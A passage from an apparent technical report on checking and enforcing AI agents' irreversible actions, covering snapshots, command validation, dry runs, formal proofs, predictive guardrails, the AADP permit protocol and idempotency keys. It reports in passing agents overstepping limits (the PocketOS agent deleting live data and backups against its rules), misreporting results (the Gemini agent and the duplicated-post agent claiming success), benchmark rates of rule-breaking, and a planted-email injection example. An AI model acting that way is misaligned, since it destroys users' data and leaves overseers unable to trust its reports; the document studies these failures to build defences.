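Both agents were wrong about the state of the system, which is what the rollback entry describes. The decision point should therefore get the entry's main facts from the platform that would perform the restore: whether a backup exists, when the platform made it, how long it will last and which account can restore it. *Remediation* also suggests that recovery may have to work without the agent, because whatever caused the mistake can spoil the repair. So the record's restore steps should be clear enough for a person to follow.

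### Parallax's automatic snapshots

A system can also take the snapshot itself instead of leaving it to the agent. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes an agent design in which the language model runs in one process and the software that carries out its actions runs in another. Before the second process overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, a component called Chronicle copies the contents and metadata of whatever the action will affect. It links the copy to the action, the time and the decision that allowed it. The agent can't alter the copies, and restoring one requires an explicit command from the user.

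This covers most of the rollback entry for a local file without any work by the agent. But by default, Chronicle keeps only 100 snapshots, and only for 30 days. If it removes the oldest whenever there are more than 100, an agent that overwrites 101 files in an afternoon would lose the first copy that same day. In that case, the time limit in the record should depend on how quickly the agent overwrites files, as well as on the date.

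Fokou argues that any action within the system's own domain can be reversed if the system saves enough beforehand. That seems too strong even for local files, since a restore can erase later work. The 280 attacks in the paper's evaluation tested whether the software blocks harmful actions, so they don't show how well Chronicle restores anything.

Fokou acknowledges that the principle may not extend to emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions. A snapshot restores only data on the user's machine, so it can't recall a message from the recipient's mailbox or a payment from someone else's bank account.

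Restoring a snapshot after a payment could even cause a second loss. Suppose the invoice agent pays a supplier €4,200, and someone then restores the firm's accounts to a copy from just before the payment. The invoice appears unpaid again, and the agent may pay it twice. Waghmare and Sufi mention another 2026 system, ACRFence, which records irreversible effects so that an agent restored from a checkpoint doesn't repeat them. A rollback entry should likewise list any outside effects that a restore will leave in place, and the log of those effects should be stored where the restore won't overwrite it.

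### When no rollback exists

If no rollback exists, the field should contain more than the word "none". An approver who is about to accept a permanent loss needs to know:

- where someone looked for a rollback, and when
- the last moment at which anyone can still stop the action
- the best available compensation, who would carry it out and what it would cost
- what would remain lost after that
- why a reversible version of the action wouldn't do

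For the €4,200 payment, the entry might record that the firm can cancel the transfer until the bank's cut-off at 16:00, and that afterwards it can only ask the supplier to return the money. For an email with salary data, the sender may have 30 seconds to cancel. After that, the firm can ask the recipient to delete the message, but it has to assume that the recipient has read it.

The decision point can also compare this entry with the cost field. If the agent estimated a low expected loss because the firm would get most of the money back, but the rollback field shows that recovery depends on a stranger's goodwill, one of the two entries is probably wrong. A person should find out which before the payment goes out.

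Looking for a reversible version of the action is often the most useful part. An agent that wants to delete a database volume can first copy it to separate storage and test that the copy restores, which gives the deletion a rollback. An agent that wants to email 5,000 customers can save a draft, or send the message to one employee first. The customer emails still can't be recovered once sent, but the test email may reveal a mistake before any customer sees it. In either case, the agent has changed its plan and needs to complete a new record for the new action.

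## What counts as evidence that the action is safe?

If an agent sends a test email to one employee before emailing 5,000 customers, the employee can confirm that the message displays properly and that its links work. She can't tell from the test whether the mailing list is the right one, or whether the firm wants the message to go out today. The evidence field therefore has to show which claim each piece of evidence supports. There are four:

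- **Form.** The system can carry out the action as written.
- **Target.** The action will affect the thing the agent means to affect.
- **Effects.** The consequences will stay within the limits in the record.
- **Intent.** The action is what the user wanted.

The PocketOS deletion would have passed only a check of the request's form. The request was valid and the volume existed, but the volume held live data, deleting it also erased the backups, and nobody had asked for the deletion.

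Sources of evidence also differ in how much they depend on the agent:

| Source | What comes from the agent | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | The proposed action | Form, and sometimes target |
| Dry run on the real system | The proposed action | Form, target, and effects inside that system |
| Simulation in a copy | The proposed action | Effects, as far as the copy matches the real system |
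| Formal proof | The action and the proof, which a separate program checks | Effects, if the description of the tools is right |
| A second model's judgement or prediction | The action and often the agent's history, including any text that misled the agent | Any of the four, but unreliably |
| The agent's own explanation | Everything | None by itself |

The first three rows apply only if the system runs the check itself. If the agent does a dry run and reports the result, the decision point again depends on the agent's word. The Gemini agent that destroyed a user's files had also reported success. The evidence must also concern the exact action in the record, because a dry run of a slightly different command proves very little.

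### Checking commands before they run

A deterministic check is a program that always gives the same answer for the same action in the same environment. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tests such checks as a defence against silent failures, in which an action has the wrong effect but produces no error message. An agent that gets an error message can try again, but after a silent failure it carries on as if the action had worked.

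The first test used 9,930 shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid examples from a collection that people had written. The rest were invalid, in four groups of 1,986: commands for programs that didn't exist, commands with broken syntax, and commands with a long or a short option that the program didn't have. (Options are settings such as "--verbose" or "-v".)

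The checker tested the syntax with the shell's own parser, looked up whether the program was installed, and compared the options with those in the program's help text.

| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists, and syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
| Both, plus long options | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Both, plus all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
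| Both, plus all options except an ambiguous kind | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All 198 false alarms in the 95.8% and 10.0% row came from the option check, because the checker had missed some real options in the help text. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command if it fails the syntax or program check, but only warning the agent about a suspicious option. The whole check typically takes under three milliseconds once the checker has read the help text.

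The 50% figure depends on the mix of errors in the test, because the syntax and program checks caught every error in two of the four equal groups and none in the other two. If an agent's mistakes are mostly wrong options, these two checks will catch far fewer than half of them. Their perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Althoubi used the same two system commands to confirm that the test commands were invalid. Leaving out the ambiguous options caused no missed errors in this test because none of the planted errors was of that kind. The false alarms are more informative, since they came from commands that people had written.

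There is almost no evidence yet about real mistakes. Althoubi tried only 42 commands from an actual model, and all were valid.

The check also covers a command's form, not its intent. A command that deletes the production database can have correct syntax, name an installed program and use only real options. Althoubi states that the checker doesn't judge whether the intended change is correct, and assumes the agent is mistaken rather than hostile. A hostile agent could choose a valid but harmful command.

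### Edits that land in the wrong place

Althoubi's second test concerns the target of an edit. It used 640 edits to 224 Python files, with the correct result of each edit set in advance. An edit can locate the code to change by line number, by function name, or by quoting the existing text. Althoubi then changed the files, as a colleague might after an agent reads a file but before its edit arrives. Some changes added or removed lines above the target, and others altered the indentation.

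| How the edit found its target | Correct after the file changed | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Text similar to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

Shifting the code by just one line made nearly every line-number edit overwrite the wrong code. Exact matching never overwrote the wrong code. It rejected an edit when it couldn't find the quoted text, and the agent could then reread the file and prepare a new edit. But it rejected more than four in five edits, so an agent working on a file that changes often would have to retry often.

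Accepting similar text seems a good compromise for edits with one part. When an edit has several parts, each part quotes less text, and the share of silent errors rises to 39.3%. Locating edits by function name was unreliable even in unchanged files, where 12.7% of those edits changed the wrong function because two functions had the same name.

Exact matching is also safe only if the software rejects the edit when the quoted text appears in more than one place. When Althoubi had it take the first match instead, 2.0% of the edits were silently wrong. The proposed remedy, Robust-Apply, requires a minimum amount of quoted text and rejects ambiguous matches. It accepts similar text only if the match scores at least 0.90 out of 1 and beats the next best by 0.20. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But it completed only about half of the single-part edits to altered files, compared with 98%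 for the looser method.

The test covered only Python code, but the same problem can arise elsewhere. A volume identifier resembles a line number because the server will act on whatever the identifier points to. A safer record would also include a condition on the target that the enforcement point can look up, for example "delete this volume, provided that only the staging environment uses it".

### Dry runs

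Rsync, a program for copying files between computers, can also delete files at the destination that no longer exist at the source. Its dry-run option lists those files without deleting them. Suppose an agent expects to delete three old files but has given rsync an empty folder as the source. The list might contain 40,000 files, and a decision point that compares it with the record can refuse the deletion.

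The same method works for many database changes. Before deleting every order that meets some condition, the system can count the orders that meet it. If the record gives the expected number as 12 but the count is 11,900, the condition is probably wrong.

Dry runs differ in how much they check. The command-line tool for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, offers two kinds. One prints the request that the tool would send, without sending it. The other sends the request to the server, which processes it but doesn't save the result. Only the second is evidence of how the server would respond, so the record should specify which kind the agent ran.

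A dry run also can't show effects that its developer didn't think to include. If Railway had offered one for deleting a volume, it would have helped PocketOS only if it also listed the backups. A dry run usually checks only one system, too. A bank might confirm that an account exists and that the balance is sufficient, but it can't confirm that the invoice is genuine. Even an accurate result can be out of date by the time the action runs.

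### Rehearsing in a copy

If a system has no dry run, or the worry is the action's effects on other systems, the agent can first try the action in a copy of the environment. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) propose this for security teams in *SENTINEL-RL*. When an attacker breaks into a company's network, the team may want to cut off a machine or disable an account. But if that machine is the only DNS server, which other machines need to find each other by name, cutting it off could do more damage than the attacker has.

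SENTINEL-RL's Response Sandbox is meant to run the proposed step in a digital twin, a simplified copy of the current network, and check for failures that spread. It then attaches an impact report to the incident record. A person must approve any irreversible step, and the agent must provide a script to reverse each action it proposes.

The paper doesn't report any test of the sandbox. Vallabhaneni and colleagues measured how fast the system loads data, raises alerts and recognizes attacks. On eight days of recorded traffic from Los Alamos National Laboratory that it hadn't trained on, 91% of its attack verdicts were right, and it found 87% of the attacks. The system took a median of 6.3 seconds to go from the first warning to a written recommendation, but the breakdown of that time doesn't include a sandbox step. The trained part of the system only chooses among four ways of looking up information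 and a final verdict, so these tests didn't involve cutting off a machine. Recorded traffic also couldn't have shown what happens when a machine is cut off.

A simulation can also differ from the real system in several ways:

- **It leaves something out.** A twin built from records of logins and connections would show which machines communicate, but not which ones the business can't do without.
- **It is out of date.** Someone may have added a second DNS server, or removed one, since the system made the copy.
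- **Nobody outside reacts.** In reality, an attacker who loses one machine may move to another, and a customer who receives a strange email may reply to it.
- **It is smaller.** A change that takes a second on a test database might block a large one for an hour.
- **It isn't separate.** If the copy holds the real password for the mail server, the rehearsal may send real emails.

An operator can measure some of the differences between a copy and the real system by rehearsing reversible actions on the copy, carrying them out on the real system, and comparing the results. If the results often differ, a rehearsal on that copy is poor evidence that an irreversible action is safe.

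Even an accurate rehearsal covers only the action rehearsed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ran each proposed action in a separate copy of a simulated workplace and used the result to decide whether to allow it. They measured safety with a score that falls when the agent breaks rules about tools and data. With the model Qwen3.5-27B, the rehearsals raised this score from 76.8 to 84.7 out of 100 but lowered the task completion score from 83.6 to 78.3. The agent still broke rules later in some tasks, because a safe result for one step doesn't show that its later steps will be safe.

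### Proof-Carrying Contracts

A rehearsal shows only one outcome, whereas a proof can cover every outcome that a description of the tool allows. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that an agent prove, before each tool call, that the call follows an agreed set of rules. A program called the Airlock works out the statement that needs proving, checks the agent's proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent may write the proof itself or get it from another model, and neither has to be trustworthy because the Airlock checks every step.

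In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. If it has committed €900 and wants to book a suitable room for at most €260, it can easily prove that the booking is within the limit, because the total can't exceed €1,160. If it then receives a planted email with instructions to send the passport to another address, it can't prove that doing so is within the rules, so the Airlock blocks the action.

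A designer can also put a precondition in front of a tool. Each tool comes with a model D(i, s, s′), which holds if a call with input i, starting from state s, could pass through or end in state s′. To add the precondition Pre, the designer keeps the tool but narrows its model:

D_Pre(i, s, s′) = Pre(i, s) and D(i, s, s′)

The agent must then prove that the narrowed model allows at least one state s′ and that every s′ it allows satisfies the contract's rules, C. The first requirement is needed to enforce the precondition. If Pre is false, the narrowed model allows no states, so none can violate C and the second requirement is met automatically. Without the first requirement, the agent could use the tool even when the precondition failed.

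The agent may see only part of the state, called its view, v. It therefore has to prove both statements for every state s in which the contract is active, the rules hold, and the agent would see v. For a tool that deletes volumes, Pre might be "a tested copy of this volume exists in separate storage". If the agent can't see whether there is a copy, the proof fails because some of the possible states have none, and the agent would have to look for the copy first. Ciliberto and colleagues put a precondition on the agency's fee, so the Airlock releases it only after a proof that the hotel bookings and the visa are in place.

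The state may change while the agent is working on its proof, so the proof must also cover the changes that could happen over a stated number of the Airlock's routine control steps. The request expires after those steps.

The main theorem is that the contract's rules hold at every moment while the contract is active, including partway through a call, even if the agent is hostile. The definitions and proofs are available in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The theorem assumes that the proof checker and the Airlock work correctly, and that the Airlock's own routine steps keep to the rules. To protect anything in the real world, it needs four more assumptions:

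- **Coverage.** The tool's model includes everything that could happen during a call, such as fees, partial failures and changes that other people make. If deleting a volume also deletes its backups and the model omits this, the agent can give a valid proof and still destroy them.
- **Fidelity.** The recorded state stays true. If the record shows a tested copy in storage, the copy must actually be there.
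- **Adequacy.** The rules are enough to protect what people care about. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a contract might require a flight and a hotel but forget to require that the dates match.
- **Isolation.** The agent has no other way to act. The stray token at PocketOS would have broken this assumption.

People therefore still have to check the tools' descriptions and the rules when there is a proof, but they can do this before choosing an agent and reuse the results for many calls. Some rules also depend on judgement. In the travel example, a fixed model rates the hotels, and the contract treats its recorded rating as true. A hotel could write its description to get a better rating.

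Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical evaluation to future work, including whether agents can find proofs in time and at a reasonable cost. A simple spending limit doesn't need a proof, because ordinary software can add €900 and €260 and compare the total with the limit. The method seems more useful for rules that software can't decide directly, but proofs may also be hardest to find for those rules.

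### Models that predict consequences

Few tools come with a complete formal description, so several 2026 systems instead use a trained model to predict an action's effects. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the current screen, the proposed action and a list of safety policies. The model describes the likely immediate and long-term effects and identifies any policies the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high for every action the agent has proposed, the agent gets an explanation and has to try again.

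One example is an agent that upgrades a computer's main copy of Python to get a project to run. The project then works, but other programs relied on the old version, and repairing them might mean reinstalling the whole system. A check of the immediate effect alone would probably pass the upgrade.

Chen and colleagues report over 97.6% "safety performance" on two benchmarks. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, got much lower figures when they compared SafePred with their own system on four others:

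| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs flagged | DreamGuard: safe runs flagged | SafePred: unsafe runs flagged | SafePred: safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

The two papers used different benchmarks and measures, and Lin and colleagues were testing a competitor, so this doesn't refute the original result. But it suggests that a high score on one benchmark is weak evidence of performance on another.

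DreamGuard shows the same pattern. It is a small model that keeps a running summary of what the agent has done and predicts the state after the next action. It then estimates both the immediate danger and the risk building up over several steps. For instance, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link to it, though each step looks routine. Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, and it did best on held-out runs from that benchmark. Even that result may rest on very few cases, because all seven systems they tested there have false-alarm rates that are multiples of 1/27. This suggests that the test included only 27 safe runs and that DreamGuard raised a single false alarm.

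DreamGuard's alarm thresholds were set using safe runs from SafetyDrift, so that few such runs would trigger an alarm. With the same thresholds, it flagged nearly 30% of the safe runs in AgentDojo. A firm would need to reset the thresholds using its own agents' work. DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per call, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests. The difference in speed matters if a system checks every call, but much less if it checks only irreversible ones.

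Zhao and colleagues examined whether such predictions actually make agents safer. They compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could ask for one, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate based on one. In the simulated workplace, the gate raised the safety score for all four models, but three of them completed less of their work:

| Model | Safety score, without and with the gate | Task completion, without and with the gate |
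|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 85.1 | 83.6, 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 74.5 | 85.7, 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 78.3 | 89.8, 85.2 |

In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three models. The gate also used 6.3 times as many tokens in the workplace tasks. Making the predictions optional helped less. The safety score fell for two of the four models, and agents asked for a prediction in fewer than half of the workplace tasks.

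The predictions were often worse for later steps than for the next one, which is a serious weakness when the harm is delayed. Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. If 95 of 100 steps are safe, a model that always predicts "safe" is 95% accurate but misses all five dangerous steps.

Zhao and colleagues also reversed the predictions, so that the gate tended to block actions predicted to be safe and allow those predicted to be risky. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose to 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. The agent probably broke fewer rules because it did so little, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

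In some of the recorded runs, agents treated a prediction of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without checking anything else. A person approving the action could make the same mistake. A record should label such an entry as a prediction and keep it separate from facts the system has looked up.

### The agent's explanation and the user's intent

An agent's explanation is weak evidence, but it can show a checker where to look. "I am deleting this volume because it belongs only to staging" is more useful than "This deletion is safe" because it contains a claim the platform can check. The record should therefore include the specific facts the agent is relying on, and the system should look up each one. If the system can't confirm a fact, the entry should stay marked as unknown, one of the five evidence states in EBL-Core.

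The user's intent is harder to look up because no database records it. The best evidence is the user's request or approval, quoted verbatim beside the exact action. If the agent paraphrases the request, it may repeat its own misunderstanding. A user who wrote "clear out the old test data" may not have meant the only copy of last year's results, even if the files are old, the folder is named "test" and every other check has passed. If the request could reasonably mean two things and one of them is irreversible, the system has to ask the user which they meant.

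## How does the record become a condition of acting?

If a firm only instructs its agent to complete a record before every irreversible action, the agent can still act without one, because its tools work without the record. The agent would often comply, but the PocketOS agent ignored its project rules.

Several 2026 tests measured how often models ignore such instructions. In the "threat episodes" of *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made prohibited tool calls over 98% of the time without seeing the policy and 13% to 15% of the time after seeing it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that adding an organization's rules to the prompt cut violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases. The agents lacked some of the facts they needed to apply the rules, which is a reason to assign the check to a component that can look them up.

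Where the agent reads a rule also matters. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) put the same rule either in the user's instruction or in a document in the agent's working environment. The model gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 12.9% of tasks when it was in the instruction and in 64.9% when it was in a document. All 12 models broke the rule more often when it was in a document, although for six of them the difference was about five percentage points or less. A firm that requires records only in its staff handbook should therefore expect some agents to skip them.

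Enforcement means that the action can't run without a permit, whatever the model has read or decided.

### The messages in AADP

AADP, Saha's protocol for decision points and enforcement points, sets out how to do this. It is one independent author's Internet-Draft and has no standing as a standard, although Saha lists "Standards Track" as its intended status. The version described here dates from 20 August 2026. For the €4,200 supplier payment, the exchange would go as follows:

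1. **Request.** The enforcement point sends the type of action, the payee and amount, a unique request number, the time, a written reason and the source of the proposal. It must also give the cost if a spending limit applies.
2. **Stored intent.** The decision point checks the request, reserves the money and saves the request and its decision in permanent storage.
3. **Verdict.** The decision point replies with one of six verdicts and a reason code.
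4. **Permit.** If the verdict is "permit", the reply includes a permit number and any conditions.
5. **Action.** The enforcement point sends the payment to the bank.
6. **Report.** The enforcement point reports success, failure, a timeout or that it made no attempt. The decision point saves this and links it to the intent.

The decision point must save the intent before it returns the permit. If it returned the permit first and then crashed, the payment could go out without any record that the system had allowed it. If it saves the intent first, a crash leaves an intent without a result, which an operator can find and investigate. Saha also prohibits combining the decision and the report in a single call, because the decision point would then have to wait for a bank it doesn't control.

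A model usually writes the reason, so AADP keeps it for later readers but doesn't let it affect the verdict. AADP treats the stated source of the proposal the same way. If it were more lenient with requests from a scheduling program, an agent could get the same leniency by claiming to be a scheduling program.

The permit is weaker than EBL-Core's. It contains no digest of the action. Anyone who obtains it can use it unless the operator ties it to one enforcement point, as Saha recommends. The decision point also has to trust the enforcement point to carry out the action it described. A compromised enforcement point could request permission to pay €42 and then send €4,200. Saha plans to add a signed permit tied to the exact action.

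### Tiers, verdicts and obligations

The operator assigns each type of action to one of four tiers:

| Tier | Name | What may happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | observe | The agent may read, with no outside effect |
| 1 | auto | The action may run automatically but must be reversible |
| 2 | auto_capped | The action may run automatically within budgets |
| 3 | confirm | A person must approve the action first |

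Other rules can raise the tier for a particular request, and the reply must then give both tiers and the reason. The verdict determines what the enforcement point does next:

| Verdict | What the enforcement point must do |
|---|---|
| permit | Act, then report exactly once |
| deny | Not act |
| propose | Not act, and pass on the reference for a person's approval |
| dry_run | Not act, though it may simulate the action |
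| observe | Read freely, with no report |
| replay | Follow the earlier verdict on the same request, and not act again |

In Saha's worked example, a transfer of €4,000 is normally in tier 2, but a rule about its effects raises it to tier 3. The decision point replies "propose", and a person approves the transfer. The enforcement point then sends a new request that refers to the approval, which can be used only once. The new request needs a new number, because a request with the old number would always return "propose". The decision point checks everything again, so the transfer is still blocked if someone has used the kill switch (a control that stops all governed actions) since the approval.

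A permit can also carry obligations, conditions the enforcement point must meet. The draft defines four: report the result, act before a deadline, keep until a stated time whatever is needed to undo the action, and run the action in an isolated environment. An enforcement point that doesn't recognize an obligation must not act. So if a firm starts requiring isolation for certain commands, an outdated enforcement point will not run those commands, rather than run them without isolation.

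### Can an irreversible action run automatically?

The draft's summary includes a rule that "an irreversible action is never executed autonomously". The detailed version is narrower, since an action goes to a person only if it is at tier 1 ("auto") and has no registered means of reversal. Tier 2 actions must stay within their budgets but do not have to be reversible.

Suppose a firm puts supplier payments in tier 2, with a daily budget of €10,000 and no registered way to reverse them. Taken literally, the rule doesn't cover the €4,200 payment, so the payment would go out without approval.

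Other parts of the draft suggest that Saha didn't intend this. The reason code for a missing reversal command describes an irreversible action as one that "cannot auto-execute", without mentioning a tier. A rule about effects could also move the payment to tier 3, as in the worked example, but the operator has to write that rule. Two developers could therefore follow the draft and build systems that treat the same payment differently. The September revision has the same wording. Extending the detailed rule to tier 2 would remove the doubt. Until then, operators should put every irreversible action in tier 3.

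Tier 1 also has a gap, because it counts an action as reversible if someone has registered a compensating command for it. A firm could register "send a correction" as the reversal of an email, and the agent could then send emails automatically. Saha advises against calling an action reversible if the reversal depends on an outside party, but a decision point can't easily detect when an operator has ignored this advice.

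### How the request compares with the five fields

An AADP request contains only part of a pre-action record:

| Part of the record | In AADP |
|---|---|
| Exact action | The type of action and its details |
| Permission | A reference to an approval, if there is one; the rules are in the decision point's policy |
| Cost | Direct spending, but not expected loss |
| Dependencies | No field |
| Rollback | Not in the request; the operator registers a reversal command at the decision point |
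| Evidence of safety | Only the written reason, which can't affect the verdict |

A request to delete the PocketOS volume would have contained the volume's identifier and a cost of zero, without mentioning the backups. Saha's September version allows references to outside evidence, which the decision point must retrieve and verify itself, but the request still has no named field for them. AADP is therefore better seen as a way to enforce a record than as a complete record. A firm would have to add the missing fields and have the decision point check them.

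A payment request contains the amount twice, once in the payment details and once as the cost, and the draft doesn't require them to match. A request to pay €4,200 at a stated cost of €42 might use up only €42 of the budget, so the decision point should calculate the cost from the payment details.

Saha's software, onedoor, takes about half a millisecond on one machine to make a decision and record the report, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. But the software is at an early stage, and one of its five enforcement points, an experimental example, sends its report when it receives the permit rather than after the action, so the log could show a payment that never happened. According to the September draft, onedoor also rejects the draft's own sample request because of how the amount is written.

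### Where to intercept the action

The enforcement point has to sit somewhere between the model and the bank. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, compare three places:

| Place | What it can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent framework | The full call, the agent's identity and the framework's state | Needs a separate adapter for each framework |
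| At the tool protocol, such as MCP | Every call and result sent through the protocol, from any framework | Misses actions that bypass the protocol |
| On the network connection to the model provider | The text sent to the model and its replies | Has to reconstruct calls from raw traffic, and may not know which agent made them |

The network connection in the last row runs to the company that provides the model, not to the bank. A program on that connection could remove a proposed payment from the model's reply, but the instruction that reaches the bank wouldn't pass through it.

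The check has to happen before the tool runs, wherever it is placed. Some agent frameworks let a check block only the tool's result, after the tool has run. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this post-action denial and point out that it can't enforce a rule on an irreversible operation. It could make things worse for a payment, because the money would be gone but the agent wouldn't receive the result and might pay again. Their software comes with a list of the frameworks in which it can block an action beforehand. The paper's experiments measure how often agents fail together, so they don't show how well a check works in any of the three places.

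There are other places besides these three, although Bhardwaj and colleagues claim there are not. If an agent writes a script that deletes files and then runs it, a check on the agent's tools may receive only the command to run the script. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore enforces rules in the operating system, and its tests include effects an agent causes indirectly through another program.

The check could also run on the system that receives the request, such as Railway's server, which is the option Crane favoured. Every request has to pass through that system, so it seems the best place for the final check on an irreversible action. It may have little information about what the user asked for, but a check inside the agent framework can supply that context.

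### A crash after the payment is sent

Even with a valid permit, the enforcement point may not know whether the payment happened. Suppose it crashes at the wrong moment:

| Time | Event | In the decision point's log |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The decision point saves the intent and returns the permit | Intent |
| 14:00:01 | The enforcement point sends the payment | Intent |
| 14:00:02 | The bank pays the supplier €4,200 | Intent |
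| 14:00:03 | The enforcement point crashes before recording the bank's reply | Intent |
| 14:05:00 | The enforcement point restarts | Intent, no result |

The log would look the same if the crash had come just before the enforcement point sent the payment. If the enforcement point assumes the payment failed and tries again, the supplier gets €8,400. But if it assumes the payment succeeded, the supplier may get nothing.

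Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, a design for software that runs agents over long periods, separates three cases after a crash:

- If there is no stored intent, the action never started.
- If there is an intent and the system can establish that sending never began, it cancels the intent and releases anything it had reserved.
- If sending may have begun, the outcome is unknown, and the system must not repeat the action automatically.

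Zhang doesn't accept a timeout, a missing reply or a crash as evidence that an action didn't happen. Similarly, Saha requires the enforcement point to report a timeout and leave the matter to the bank or an operator unless it can establish that the payment had no effect. A single-use permit doesn't solve the problem, because it limits what the decision point authorizes, not what the bank does with a message it has already received.

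Checking before a retry helps, but the check can miss an action that is still being processed. In one test from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a release announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the account's recent posts, then published again. The original post went through after 90 seconds, so the announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported the task as completed. An enforcement point that checks a bank's list of payments could likewise allow a duplicate payment if the first were still in a queue.

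### A key shared with the recipient

The better remedy is an idempotency key, a string that identifies one intended payment. The enforcement point sends the key with the instruction, and the bank stores it. If a second instruction arrives with the same key, the bank returns the earlier result instead of paying again. In another trace from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, the same model attached a key to a post on Mastodon, another social network. The request timed out too, but the retry didn't create a second post.

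The key must be the same for every attempt at one payment and different for every new payment. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds it from the details of the action:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The payload is the content of the request, and the timestamp bucket is a period such as an hour. If the software recalculates the key for each attempt and the bucket is one hour, a payment sent at 14:59 and retried at 15:01 would have two different keys, and the bank could pay twice. Two separate payments of the same amount to the same supplier within an hour could also share a key, and the bank would make only one. It is safer to create the key once and save it with the intent before sending anything.

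Saha suggests deriving the key from the permit. That works while the permit stays the same, but a later attempt under a new permit would get a new key. The key should therefore be tied to the payment and reused under any later permit for it. The September draft adds that the enforcement point must not send the permit number itself to the bank as a key.

If the bank doesn't accept keys, the enforcement point can retry only after confirming that the first attempt failed. *Verified Tool Calls* acknowledges that this leaves a short period in which duplicates are still possible.

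### Tools that claim to be safe to repeat

Even when MCP's idempotentHint is accurate, it does not replace a key. Li (2026), in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*, tested an MCP file tool that carries this hint. In one test, the original write stalled, the retry succeeded, and the agent saved newer text. The original write then resumed and damaged the newer text. This or something similar happened in six of nine unprotected runs.

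Li also ran 27 checks in which a database completed a write but its reply never arrived:

| Rule after the lost reply | Completed correctly | Completed wrongly | Left unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry anyway | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Retry only if a late repeat couldn't undo later work | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait for the original reply | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Li chose these cases to expose particular failures, so they don't show how often retries go wrong in practice. The selective rule does best here because some database writes are harmless to repeat. Repeating a payment without a key moves more money each time, so the rule would leave that payment unfinished for a person to resolve.

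A success message can also arrive too early. Li had a browser tool click a button on a page that saved its data five seconds later. In all three trials, the tool reported a successful click before the page had saved anything. The final report on a payment should therefore distinguish "the bank accepted the instruction" from "the bank made the payment".

### When the decision point is unreachable

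If the enforcement point can't reach the decision point, AADP offers three settings:

- **fail_closed** stops every governed action. Saha recommends this one.
- **fail_static** allows only actions on a saved list, all from tiers 0 and 1, that need no budget, approval or obligation. The enforcement point must send its records to the decision point later.
- **fail_open** lets actions run. It must never be the default.

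The operator has to choose a failure mode explicitly. Under fail_static, an irreversible action could still run if someone had wrongly put it in tier 1. An enforcement point that can't reach the decision point also can't detect that somebody has used the kill switch, so it might keep allowing actions the firm is trying to stop. For agents that can take irreversible actions, fail_closed is the safer choice, though the firm then needs another way to make urgent payments during an outage.

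A failure inside the decision point should count as an outage too. Saha advises against returning an ordinary refusal when the decision point's budget records are unavailable, because staff might look for a fault in the request when the fault is in the system. But the decision point should refuse a request it can't read.

### Records of refusals

A log of completed actions doesn't show the agent's blocked attempts. If an agent has proposed the same blocked payment 30 times with slightly different amounts, someone should investigate, but the log wouldn't show any of those attempts. Bradley B (2026), in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, another Internet-Draft, proposes that the decision point sign and keep refusals as carefully as approvals. B claims that very few systems keep refusals, but gives no figures.

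A refusal doesn't show that the action was prevented if the action could bypass the decision point. If the decision point only advises another system, that system may have taken the action anyway. Under B, each record would therefore state whether the component that made the decision also enforces it.

The order of events also needs proof. If the firm's log and the bank's log both list a payment of €4,200, they confirm the payment but don't show that the approval came first, because someone could have added it afterwards. B proposes that the decision point create an unpredictable, single-use code, and that the payment be blocked without it. If the bank's record contains that code, the payment must have come after the decision.

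AADP's log must also record refusals, and nobody may change or delete its entries. Each entry must identify the policy behind the decision, and the decision point must keep old versions of the policy. Otherwise, an operator could raise a spending limit, make a payment and restore the old limit, and nobody could later check whether the payment followed the rules.

### Routes around the enforcement point

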